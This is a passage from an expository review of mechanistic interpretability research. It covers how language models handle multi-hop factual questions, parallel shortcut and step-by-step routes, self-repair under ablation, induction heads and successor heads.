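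At least one back-patch produced the right answer for up to 66% of the questions a model had got wrong. The researchers tried many pairs of layers and needed the correct answer to recognise a successful pair, so the model couldn't reach this rate by itself. But the result is good evidence that the model often had the necessary information and reached it too late. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly concludes from this and later research that upper layers often don't use a bridge entity that the model has correctly retrieved.

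The order of steps across layers may be less regular than these examples suggest. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) calls the idea that successive steps occur in successive layers the "hop-aligned circuit" hypothesis, and treats it as still needing to be tested.

### Questions without shortcuts

Even a bridge entity that appears on cue might contribute little if the model also has a direct link from the song to the mother. In November 2024, the team behind the "Superstition" experiments published a stricter test. One of its questions concerned the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year of Scarlett Johansson's birth, where the bridge entity is 1984. The team filtered the questions in several steps:

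1. They chose relations and facts that offered few opportunities for guessing, and dropped cases in which names partly matched.
2. They removed questions whose first item and answer appeared together in large collections of training text.
3. They removed questions that a model could answer from only part of the prompt.
4. They scored each model only on questions for which it knew both separate facts.

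Success then depended heavily on the type of bridge entity. The best models answered about 80% of the questions correctly when the bridge was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. Researchers could also read the bridge entity from the models' internal states more often for the kinds of question the models answered well. Filtering by co-occurrence can miss shortcuts, because companies don't publish the training data of their commercial models and researchers can only search public collections. Missed shortcuts could inflate the 80%, but they couldn't explain the same models' poor results with years.

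Testing models on invented facts helps rule out memorised answers, because a made-up person can't have appeared in the original training data. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on such facts. The models could combine an invented fact with one they already knew, which neither memorisation nor a shortcut can explain. This shows that models can sometimes carry out both steps without writing anything down. They failed to combine two invented facts, but this result is harder to interpret, because a model may store a fact from a short round of fine-tuning differently from one that appeared many times in pretraining.

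### The compositionality gap

Press, Zhang and colleagues (2022) coined the term "compositionality gap" for a model's failures on two-step questions when it can answer each step separately. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap in newer models on a wider range of tasks. They calculated how often a model got the combination wrong when it got every separate step right.

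Their 18 tasks included:

- facts, such as going from a landmark to its country to that country's capital
- words, such as finding the antonym of an English word and translating it into Spanish, German or French
- arithmetic, such as adding 100 to a number and doubling the result
- reversing a word after removing its last letter
- rotating the hue of a colour and naming the result

Each of their main prompts contained ten solved examples, such as film titles paired with years, and then a new title, without describing any of these steps. They chose this format to avoid pushing the model towards working in steps, whereas the two earlier studies had spelled out both relations in the question.

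Llama 3 3B failed on 20% to 100% of the combinations for which it could do every step, depending on the task. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested a wider set of models on four tasks with 100 examples each. The table compares the smallest and largest models in two families. It then compares two ordinary models with reasoning models of the same generation, which can write out intermediate work before they answer.

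| Comparison | Gap in the first model | Gap in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B and 405B | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1B and 32B | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini (reasoning) | 49% | 18% |

Increasing model size helped less and less, and the gap was no smaller for the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 405B than for the 70B model. But some of these failures come from the format, because a model that sees only titles and years has to infer the rule as well as apply it. When the researchers added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster with size, and Llama 3 70B came substantially closer to closing it. The percentages therefore reflect both difficulty combining two steps and difficulty recognising which two steps to combine.

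### Tasks with and without a readable middle step

Khandelwal and Pavlick then looked at how Llama 3 3B arrived at its correct answers. They applied the logit lens to each layer, at every token from the start of the question to the point where the model answers, and recorded the reciprocal rank of the input, the bridge entity and the answer. The reciprocal rank is 1 for the top-ranked token, 0.5 for the second and 0.1 for the tenth. They used the highest value the bridge entity reached at any layer or token as a rough score for how compositional the processing was, meaning how much the model seemed to compute the middle step.

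On average across correct answers, the input became readable first, then the bridge entity, then the answer, but tasks differed sharply. When the model turned "bogus" into "auténtico", the English antonym "authentic" was clearly readable before the Spanish word, and nearly every example of that task followed this pattern. In nearly every example that asked for the birth year of a film's director, the year became readable but the director never did. Khandelwal and Pavlick call this second kind of processing direct. Tasks of the same form could also show different patterns, as "add 10, then double" and "add 100, then double" did.

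Individual examples also fell mostly into two groups. In 82% of them, the bridge entity's score was either at least 0.5, meaning the lens ranked it first or second at some point, or below 0.1, meaning the lens never ranked it in the top ten. The share was 77% to 85% in four other Llama and OLMo models. Some tasks divided less clearly, and the examples of "add 100, then double" were spread more evenly over the range.

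Khandelwal and Pavlick suspected that the kind of processing a task gets might depend on whether the model already represents the two-step relation as a single step. Each token has an input vector, which the model uses to read it, and an output vector, which the model uses to score it as a possible continuation. If adding one fixed vector to the input vectors of film titles led to the output vectors of the right years, the model would have little need to identify the director first. For each task, the researchers fitted such a vector on 100 examples and measured how well it worked on the rest.

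The bridge entity was less readable in tasks where this fit was better. Across the 12 tasks with enough correct answers to analyse, the fit accounted for 65% of the variation in the compositional score (r² = 0.65), and the average over five models was 0.66. This relationship is strong, but it rests on few tasks. It doesn't establish that the model adds a fixed vector, because a more flexible kind of mapping predicted the score almost as well (average r² = 0.53), and Khandelwal and Pavlick leave open which one models compute. Every answer to the film question is a year, so if the output vectors for years resemble each other, a fixed vector could land near the right one without capturing anything about films.

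The compositional score was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22 across tasks). The middle step looked weaker for wrong answers when all tasks were combined, but the difference largely disappeared when the researchers looked at each task separately. The model often answered wrongly even when the bridge entity was readable, which fits the back-patching results. It could also do well on a task where no bridge entity was readable. On these tasks, then, whether the middle step can be found is a poor guide to whether the model will be right.

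### Does an unreadable middle step mean there isn't one?

The logit lens can detect a bridge entity only if the model represents it in a form close to its output vocabulary. Khandelwal and Pavlick also had to search for the first token of each intermediate answer, because the lens reads one token at a time. An antonym is usually a single word that its first token identifies fairly well, but the first token of "Martin Scorsese" would be something like "Martin", which many other names share. A model could represent Scorsese as a particular person and use that representation to find the year without coming close to outputting his first name.

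The researchers repeated the analysis with a second method, which copies a vector into another prompt designed to make the model output the corresponding token. This gave broadly similar patterns, but the correlation with the fixed vectors fell to r² = 0.30. The second method may be worse at finding these variables, as they suggest, but either way the strength of the result depends on the method used to read the model's internal state.

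Interventions are a better test, and Khandelwal and Pavlick ran them on pairs of tasks that share a first step. In one task, for example, the model finds a German antonym for "philosophical", with "practical" as the bridge entity. The researchers saved the vector from the place where the bridge was most readable and patched it into a run in which the model was finding a Spanish antonym for "bogus". If the vector carried "practical" in a usable form, the model should move towards "práctico", which neither run would have produced by itself.

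The model's answer did shift that way, but only modestly. On the researchers' scale, the original Spanish answer fell by 0.95 on average, and the Spanish translation of the new antonym rose by 0.20. The German translation rose by 0.24, so the vector also carried either the finished German answer or some information about the task of translating into German. The rise in the Spanish word is evidence that the model uses the antonym, although the patch lowered the old answer more than it raised the new one.

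Effects were smaller for products, where the model goes from a product to the company that makes it and then to that company's headquarters or chief executive. Effects were larger in runs with a readable bridge entity than in runs without one, which is evidence that the two groups really differ. In the arithmetic tasks, the patch mainly carried over the other run's final answer, so it provides little evidence about a middle step.

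These patching experiments don't test films, the clearest case of direct processing. The method needs two tasks with the same first step, and only one task in the set starts by going from a film to its director. The researchers also patched at a fixed layer and relative position, which they chose because readable bridge entities were strongest there. If the model represented the director elsewhere or in another form, this patch would miss it. For films, "direct" should therefore mean that the logit lens found no director. Khandelwal and Pavlick similarly concede that their methods decode only some of the relevant structure.

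The label also applies to a particular kind of prompt, a list of titles and years that never mentions directors. Asking the same model for "the birth year of the director of *Cape Fear*" might lead it to represent Scorsese, as the earlier studies found for singers and performers.

### Two and three steps without written reasoning in 2026

Newer models are much better at answering such questions without written reasoning (chain of thought, or CoT). Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested them on questions like "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" He chose questions that combined facts with little connection to each other, and made sure that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. He also avoided descriptions that work almost like names. For instance, a model may treat "the 17th US president" as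 another way to write "Andrew Johnson", which would remove a step.

The models had to answer immediately, with no explanation. In some tests, Greenblatt added a count from 1 to 300 after the question as filler. The filler was the same for every question and contained no intermediate results, but it gave the model more token positions at which to compute.

| Model | Two steps | Two steps with filler | Three steps | Three steps with filler |
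|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

The much older GPT-4 scored 9.7% on two steps and 3.9% on three. In most of the questions, an intermediate answer is a number, such as an age or an atomic number, similar to the years that models often got wrong in the 2024 test. The two sets of questions differ too much for a direct comparison, but 60% is far higher than 5%. Greenblatt couldn't switch off Gemini's reasoning, so he marked any response that came with reasoning as wrong. He estimated a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had significantly inflated the scores.

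Every model he tested was at or near chance on four steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since gone further. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without...*, compared it with the company's GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 questions, many of them newly invented. Both models had to answer immediately, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any response. One group of questions goes from a capital city to the inventor its airport is named after, then to the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and then to the element with that atomic number. Subramani made the question longer by describing the city less and less directly.

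| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name (Belgrade) | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps when at least one requires a fairly rare fact, and Sol's at two or three. Accuracy falls steadily as the description gets longer, as we would expect if Astra has to resolve each part. But the results come from a few hand-picked questions, each asked 20 or 50 times. The bottom row is weak evidence because most surnames have between about four and ten letters, so a model that ignored the geography and guessed a typical length could sometimes name the right element.

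Subramani describes Astra as a looped transformer, which passes its internal state through the same layers more than once, and he favours this as the explanation for the improvement. A bridge entity that emerges in a late layer could then return to the early layers, where the model can look up the next fact. Looping would build into the model what Biran and colleagues did by hand with back-patching. According to Subramani, OpenAI attributes the gain to a more intelligent model, not to recurrence. These tests record only answers, so they can't show which explanation is right or whether Astra represents each bridge entity.

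The ability doesn't appear automatically with training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on models trained from scratch with up to 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text. The prompt gave the birth years of three people, then said which of them each of three new people shared a birth year with. When asked for a new person's birth year, no model reliably beat guessing, which would be right 33.3% of the time. The models only had to follow a link and read off a year, without recalling any facts from training. By contrast, when Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables with all the facts it needed and repeated the problem, it answered all the two-step and three-step questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-step ones.

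Written reasoning turns a two-step question into two single-step ones. Once a model has written "Martin Scorsese directed *Cape Fear*", the bridge entity is part of the text it reads, so the model can start the second step from the first layer. With reasoning allowed, Opus 4.5 scored 96.8% across Greenblatt's questions, including the four-step ones that no model in his tests could answer immediately.

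## Can a shortcut and a step-by-step route contribute to the same answer?

A shortcut and a step-by-step route can both contribute to the same answer, because every component adds to the same logits. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, some components can reach "Austin" by way of Texas while others link "Dallas" directly to "Austin". The output alone isn't enough to determine how much each contributed, and being able to read the intermediate step, "Texas", from the model's activations doesn't rule out a shortcut.

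### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues found both routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model assigned "Austin" a probability of 98%. They traced this answer with an attribution graph, the kind of map they also used for addition. They built it in four stages:

1. They trained a transcoder with 30 million features to stand in for the model's MLPs.
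2. They ran the prompt through this substitute model, keeping the original model's attention patterns. Wherever the transcoder's output differed from the real one, they added an error term, so that the substitute gave exactly the same answer.
3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, then discarded those that contributed little.
4. They labelled the remaining features by the texts that activate them and the words they promote, and grouped similar ones by hand. Several features for different Texas-related contexts became one "Texas" group.

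In the resulting graph, the "Dallas" features activate the Texas group, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals in general. Together, these two groups make "Austin" more likely. The graph also has a direct connection from "Dallas" to the features that promote "Austin", which skips the Texas group.

The researchers then intervened in the real model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model still named state capitals, but its top answers were Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). Next, they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated California features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento" with 97% probability. Features for Georgia produced "Atlanta", and features for the Byzantine Empire, activated more strongly, produced "Constantinople".

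The swaps are good evidence that the model uses its representation of Texas, because the shortcut alone wouldn't explain the switch to Sacramento. The graph is weaker evidence. It describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a source of hypotheses. Nobody can interpret the graph's error terms, and it doesn't explain why the model attends to particular words.

An attribution graph also covers only one prompt. In a later collaboration between several laboratories, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare such graphs to records of a single run of a program, which don't directly show the general procedure. They add that transcoders can break up smooth structures, such as the circles that represent numbers, into what look like separate table entries. An attribution graph can therefore make an algorithm look more like a lookup table than it is.

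Researchers have found the Texas step in more than one model and with more than one method. The same collaboration found the Texas step and the shortcut in Gemma 2 2B. Arora and colleagues repeated the case study in Llama 3.1 8B, using the model's own neurons instead of a transcoder. They found small sets of neurons that map a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by altering those neurons' activity.

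### What a changed answer can show

Swapping Texas for California doesn't show how much the shortcut contributes. As an invented example, suppose the two routes provide all the support for "Austin", and "Sacramento" starts at zero. The swap moves the step-by-step route's contribution to "Sacramento" and leaves the shortcut's contribution with "Austin".

| Invented case | Step-by-step route | Shortcut | "Austin" after swap | "Sacramento" after swap | Answer |
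|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak shortcut | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Sacramento |
| Strong shortcut | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 | Austin |
| Strong shortcut, stronger swap | 2 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 4 | Sacramento |

In the first row, the answer flips even though the shortcut supplied a quarter of the support for "Austin", so a flip doesn't rule out a contribution from the shortcut. In the second row, the model computed the middle step but the answer doesn't flip, so the lack of a flip doesn't show that the model skipped that step.

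The third row is closer to the real experiment. Lindsey and colleagues set the Texas features to −2 times their normal activity, rather than just removing them, and set the California features to +2 times theirs. If a route's contribution changes in proportion, "Austin" gets 2.5 − 4 = −1.5 and "Sacramento" gets 4. The answer changes to "Sacramento" even though the shortcut contributed more than the step-by-step route to "Austin", so the 97% for "Sacramento" doesn't show that the shortcut was weak.

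If the swap is of normal strength, the logits are more informative than the answer alone. In the first row, "Austin" goes from leading by 4 to trailing by 2. Half of that change is the step-by-step route's contribution (6 / 2 = 3), and the average of the two leads is the shortcut's ((4 − 2) / 2 = 1). In the second row, the same calculations give 2 for the step-by-step route and 2.5 for the shortcut. These estimates are valid only if the routes' contributions add and no other component reacts to the swap.

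### Several sources for a single fact

Even a question with only one step can draw on several sources. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia-2.8B. They separated each attention head's effect on the logits according to the words it attended to, and found four kinds of contribution:

- Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise facts about it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
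- Relation heads attend to "country" and raise many countries, regardless of the subject.
- Mixed heads attend to both and do some of each.
- MLPs at the end of the prompt raise many countries without favouring the right one.

The model answers "Italy" because the subject and the relation both raise that answer's score. Subject heads respond to the subject regardless of which fact the prompt asks for. For example, in "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises the score of "basketball".

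Chughtai and colleagues call this pattern the additive motif and illustrate it with a toy model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the score for "true" if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and the model answers "true" if the total exceeds 1.5. The number 12 scores 2, while 8 scores only 1. Neither circuit tests for divisibility by 6, but their combined score gives the right answer for every whole number.

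Factual recall has no such guarantee, since a strong enough push for "Rome" could make the model answer "Rome" instead of "Italy". The study also covered only prompts where the right answer was among the model's top ten tokens, so it wasn't designed to explain failures.

Either Dallas route could select Austin by itself, but relation heads can't choose Italy over Spain. Whether researchers notice a source like the relation heads depends on their metric. Chughtai and colleagues point out that the difference between the logits for "Mary" and "John" cancels out anything that raises both names equally. The IOI circuit therefore leaves out how GPT-2 determines that the next word should be a name.

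Lindsey and colleagues found a similar combination when Claude 3.5 Haiku named the sport Michael Jordan plays. One path led from Jordan to "basketball", and another from the word "sport" to sports in general. They call parallel mechanisms "the rule, not the exception" in the prompts they examined.

### When faulty components outvote sound ones

Contributions can also add up to a wrong answer. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) gave seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters unfinished lines of code that needed one to four closing parentheses. For example, "print(str(str(str(123" needs four. Each number of parentheses from one to four has its own token, so the models had to choose the right one. All seven models were always correct when the line needed one or two parentheses, but the four GPT-2 models were never correct when it needed four.

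The researchers used the logit lens to see which of the four tokens each attention head and neuron favoured. They counted a component as sound if it was right at least 70% of the time for more than one number of parentheses. Of the 1,024 heads in CodeLlama-7B, 34 reached 70% for at least one number, seven for more than one, and one for all four. That head alone was right almost 100% of the time, slightly more often than the full model, which averaged 96%.

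Many other components raised the scores of wrong tokens along with the right one. One neuron in CodeLlama, for instance, always raised the scores of the tokens for three and four parentheses together.

Rai and colleagues tested whether faulty components were outweighing sound ones by multiplying the output of the most reliable heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Boosting ten heads in GPT-2 XL raised its accuracy on three and four parentheses from 0% to about 100%. Boosting up to 60 heads brought every model to about 100% on every version of the task, except for GPT-2 small on four parentheses, an exception the researchers couldn't explain.

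GPT-2 XL therefore already had heads that could produce the right answer, but gave them too little weight. "Sound" has a narrow meaning here, because the test prompts differed from those used to choose the heads only in the number being printed. The researchers also assumed that the components' contributions simply add up, which they acknowledge may overlook components that suppress noise from others.

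Sometimes there was more than one correct mechanism to strengthen. In Pythia-6.9B, strengthening either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads brought accuracy to about 100%. Gains on arithmetic were smaller. The largest was for multiplication in Pythia-6.9B, where accuracy rose from 14% to 35%, while accuracy on addition in Llama 3 8B rose only from 82% to 84%.

GPT-2's year comparison also seems to include unhelpful contributions. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe an attribution graph that researchers at Goodfire made for a prompt about a war that began in 1711. Some features promoted later years, but another promoted even numbers after an odd start year, which doesn't help identify later years.

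### How self-repair hides a route

Ablating a route and measuring how far the answer's logit falls often understates the route's share, because later components compensate for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a head that directly adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit. If ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair has made up the other 0.3.

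Self-repair also occurs outside GPT-2's backup name movers. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. This surprised them because the models had been trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network and so might encourage backups. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair on ordinary text in models of several families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete but sometimes overcompensated, and it varied so much from one token to the next that no fixed correction would work.

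Self-repair comes partly from how a model scales its final vector. Before computing the logits, the model divides this vector by a measure of the vector's size. Ablating a head often makes the vector smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this scaling.

Another part comes from components that normally lower the answer's score. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair after ablation of GPT-2's name movers to its two negative name movers. These heads lower the score of whichever name the model is about to output, so they lower the answer's score less when the name movers are ablated.

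The backup heads are harder to detect because they may do little until the main heads are gone. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that ablating GPT-2's name movers and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. They therefore measured each head's importance with the name movers present and again with them removed, then ranked heads by the increase. A backup head ranked above a non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model.

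Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that components switch on to repair damage. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, they identified one or two core neurons that carried much of the verdict, then varied the strength of the core's signal, λ. A value of 1 is normal, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. They found that a later component's contribution to the right verdict roughly follows a straight line:

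contribution = own + γ × λ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core. If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight, meaning it opposes the core even in the intact model. Weakening the core reduces this opposition, and reversing the core strongly enough turns it into support. A dormant backup's contribution would instead stay constant until the core's signal fell far enough to trigger it. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights.

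The straight lines are good evidence against a sudden switch in these components. But the researchers chose components that promote or suppress words for "true" and "false", so the result may not apply to all self-repair. In GPT-2's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the rule.

Both accounts imply that a single ablation can understate a route's contribution. Dividing an answer into shares may not make sense either. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes ADDER gates, in which each input contributes its own amount, from AND gates, which need both inputs, and OR gates, which need only one. Ablating one input at a time would make the shares appear to add up to 200% for an AND gate and 0% for an OR gate.

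### Attempts to measure the shares

Ahmad and colleagues measured the effect of the core neurons by replacing their activity with its value on the opposite statement, such as a false version of a true one. The correct verdict's lead over the incorrect one fell by 52.7% to 56.6%, depending on the model, and they report these figures as the core's share.

That figure depends on reversing the signal rather than removing it. In the invented Dallas example, the swap changed the lead by twice the step-by-step route's contribution, because it reduced support for "Austin" and increased support for "Sacramento". If the verdict also responds proportionally, removing the core's signal would reduce the lead by only about 27%.

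*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) gives a rough indication of how much answers to two-step questions depend on the bridge entity. The experiment used models that had learned new facts, such as a changed country of citizenship, through a method that makes the model represent the new bridge entity as it does when reading the entity's name. These models answered 51–53% of two-step questions correctly. Replacing the new entity's representation with the old one's reduced this to 12–31%.

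Much of the success therefore depended on the bridge entity at the altered location. The remaining correct answers could have come from another route or from traces of the new entity elsewhere in the model. These figures also can't be applied to Dallas and Austin, because a model has little chance to learn a shortcut for new facts, whereas "Dallas" and "Austin" often appear together in ordinary text.

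## Which mechanisms work across many kinds of input?

A mechanism can be general because it recurs in many models or because it handles many kinds of input within one model. Neither implies the other. Every model might store the capital of France in much the same way, but the mechanism would work for only one question. A single model might also add any two numbers by a method that no other model uses. Recurrence suggests that a mechanism isn't just an accident of one training run, but only the range of inputs it handles bears on whether it is an algorithm.

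It is unclear what it means for two models to share a mechanism. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, notes that an attention head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so it can't be used to match heads across models. Two heads might instead correspond because they perform the same function, emerge at the same stage of training, sit at a similar depth, connect to similar components or occupy a similar region of weight space. Heads can match on one of these criteria and differ on another. Trott compared nine training runs of Pythia models at each of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Heads that attend to the preceding token tended to emerge after about 2 billion tokens of training, but their depth varied much more than their timing.

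### Continuing a repeated pattern

Previous-token heads and induction heads form a circuit that continues text of the form "A B … A" with B. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) describe this circuit in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. A previous-token head in an early layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of B carries the information that A came before it. When A appears again, the induction head uses this information to attend to B and raises B's logit. GPT-2 also uses induction heads in the IOI task.

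If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text, an induction head raises the probability of B when A appears again. This rule works for any A and B, so Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and raise that token's logit. A table of common word pairs might supply "York" after "New", but it can't continue a random sequence.

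Olsson and colleagues examined 34 models throughout training and found that induction heads formed abruptly and early in models with more than one layer. One-layer models never developed them, as we would expect if the mechanism needs two heads in sequence. When the researchers changed the architecture so that a single head could search for a position by the token before it, one-layer models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text.

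A rule that applies to every input can still give wrong answers. Induction, for example, is an algorithm for continuing repeated patterns but only a heuristic for predicting prose. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs" is followed twice by "Dursley" and then by "Potter". Models became worse at predicting that "Potter" after their induction heads formed.

Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, by matching similar tokens as well as identical ones. Their evidence for this was causal in small models but mainly correlational in large ones. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) suggests that copying involves more than one kind of head. In Llama and OLMo models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, few if any heads mattered both for copying the next random token and for copying later tokens of a concept. Showing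 that a head can copy anything literally therefore doesn't show that it also copies by meaning.

### From Monday to Tuesday

Successor heads change what they copy. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found attention heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday", "3" into "4" and "March" into "April". They describe the mechanism as a short path through the model:

logits = W_U × W_OV × MLP₀(W_E × token)

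W_E converts the token into a vector, and MLP₀ is the model's first MLP layer. W_OV gives what the head would write if it attended only to this token, and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The researchers could calculate this for any token without running the model on a sentence.

The test for successor heads covers eight sequences: the numbers 1 to 200, the number words up to "twenty", "first" to "tenth", the days, the months, abbreviations of both, and the letters. A head passes on "Monday" if it raises the logit of "Tuesday" more than that of any other day. A head that passes on more than 50% of the tokens counts as a successor head. The test compares "Tuesday" only with other days, so passing doesn't mean that the model would answer "Tuesday". Numbers also make up 200 of the 294 items listed, so a head can have a high overall pass rate without handling every sequence.

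Gould and colleagues found successor heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. Some models, including GPT-2 Large, had none. In Pythia-1.4B, the model they studied most closely, the best head scored eight times as high as the next best.

The first MLP can't produce the successor alone. Decoding the state of GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B just after that layer gave the right successor less than 1% of the time. For example, "Sunday" led to "morning", and "first" led to "time".

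Roman numerals, which were left out of the eight sequences used to identify the heads, served as a further test. The successor heads of many models, including every tested Pythia model with at least a billion parameters, also scored well on these, but those of the original Llama-7B did not. The models had probably still seen many Roman numerals in training.

### A shared code for place in a sequence

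One head could handle both months and numbers if the model represented "February" as the sum of "second place" and "month". Gould and colleagues developed a method to separate these parts and recombine them across tokens. For example, adding "second place" from "two" to "month" from "January" should give "February". On pairs held out from training, the recombined vector always decoded to the right token.

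The method also extracted the right place from Roman numerals, except for I, V and X. These came out as 9, 22 and 24, their places in the alphabet.

The successor head itself handled the recombined vectors less well. It produced the right next item for 90% of the held-out pairs but only 12.5% of the combinations with Roman numerals. The two-part description must therefore leave out something that affects the head's output.

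To analyze the place code, the researchers used sparse autoencoders to split the output of the first MLP into features. For each number, they looked for the feature whose removal most reduced the probability of the next number. Numbers with the same last digit usually shared this feature. The researchers call these the "mod 10" features, f₀ to f₉. The feature f₂ is present in "2", "32" and "172", and also in "second", "twelve" and "February". Passing f₂ alone through the head raised the scores of numbers ending in 3.

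A separate method gave similar results. The researchers trained a linear classifier on numerals alone to identify the last digit of a token's place in its sequence, then applied it to words and Roman numerals. It was right for 94 of 102 tokens. The eight errors included "January", "December" and three of the seven days.

If the head really reads these features, changing them should change its output. Gould and colleagues tested this with vector arithmetic:

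MLP₀("fifth") − k × f₅ + k × f₇

Here k sets the size of the change. The new vector should act like "seventh" and make the head raise "eighth" more than any other item in the sequence, which it did. For changes that raised the last digit, the arithmetic worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months.

Adding mod 10 features to change a number's last digit worked much less well for lowering the digit than for raising it. Successor heads favour later items over earlier ones, and the added feature was often too weak to overcome this bias. In two thirds of the attempts to lower the last digit of a number in the twenties, the result was ten too high. The mod 10 features don't contain this bias, so the head must also use other information about numbers.

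The arithmetic failed completely on days and letters. On months, f₁ acted like "November", the eleventh month, rather than "January", the first. Both numbers end in 1, and the features alone can't distinguish numbers that share a last digit. For example, f₂ can't distinguish 2 from 12 or 32. Something else in the representation has to supply the tens and the type of sequence.

### What successor heads do in ordinary text

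Gould and colleagues also studied the Pythia-1.4B head on 128 random passages from the model's training data. They replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with an average and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Cases where the next token was the successor of a token in the text accounted for 38% of the head's benefit. Other ablations that included the head's direct contribution gave 27% to 33%.

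The same head also helped to form acronyms. For instance, it favoured "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (". In other cases, it copied an earlier token or favoured a later item that wasn't the immediate successor, such as "third" after "first".

The head was most consistent in numbered lists. In all 64 examples the researchers collected, it contributed more to the right next number than any other head. They call it necessary for this task, but the test ranked the heads' contributions and didn't show that the model would give the wrong number without this head.

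A successor head also needs other components to find the item it should increment. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (Lan, Torr and Barez, 2023) used prompts that give the birth months of three people in order, such as February, March and April, and stop just before the fourth person's month. GPT-2 small has to pick out the months from the other words before it can continue with "May".

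One study found that a language model uses several of the same components to continue sequences of numerals, number words and months. An attention head in layer 4 links neighbouring members of a sequence. It responded to months in order but not to shuffled numerals in the same prompt. A head in layer 7 passes information about recent members to the end of the prompt, and a head in layer 9 then attends to the last member.

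Ablating the layer 9 head reduced performance by 28% to 43%, depending on the type of sequence. Ablating the MLP in that layer reduced it by more than 90%, and Lan and colleagues conclude that this MLP does most of the calculation of the next item. So the short path from a successor head to the output is only part of the mechanism in GPT-2 small. The model still uses the larger set of components for all three types of sequence.

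Attention patterns are a poor way to find the important heads. Successor heads attend strongly to the current token when it is the one to increment, so Xu used this pattern to choose candidate heads in three models tested on successor sequences. In OLMoE 1B-7B, ablating the five best candidates lowered accuracy by only 2 percentage points, while ablating the preceding-token heads lowered it by 58. Xu didn't score heads by their output, so the model may still have successor heads.

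### Checking a price against two limits

Induction and successor heads carry out simple operations. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) looked for an algorithm with several variables in Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions. They asked it to say "yes" if a price lay between two limits, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and "no" otherwise. Alpaca answered 85% of these questions correctly.

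The study considered four algorithms that would all solve the task perfectly, so correct answers couldn't show which one the model used. It therefore used causal abstraction, which tests whether interventions on the model have the effects that an algorithm predicts.

For example, suppose Alpaca is first given $3.50 with the limits $1.30 and $8.55, so the correct answer is "yes". A second prompt gives $2.00 with the limits $4.00 and $9.00, so the price is too low but does not exceed the upper limit. If Alpaca checks the limits separately, copying the result of the lower-limit check from the second prompt into the first should change the answer to "no", while copying the result of the upper-limit check should leave it unchanged.

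Wu and colleagues trained a search method to find the directions in Alpaca's activations that best matched each algorithm's variables. The table gives the highest share of interventions that had the predicted effect.

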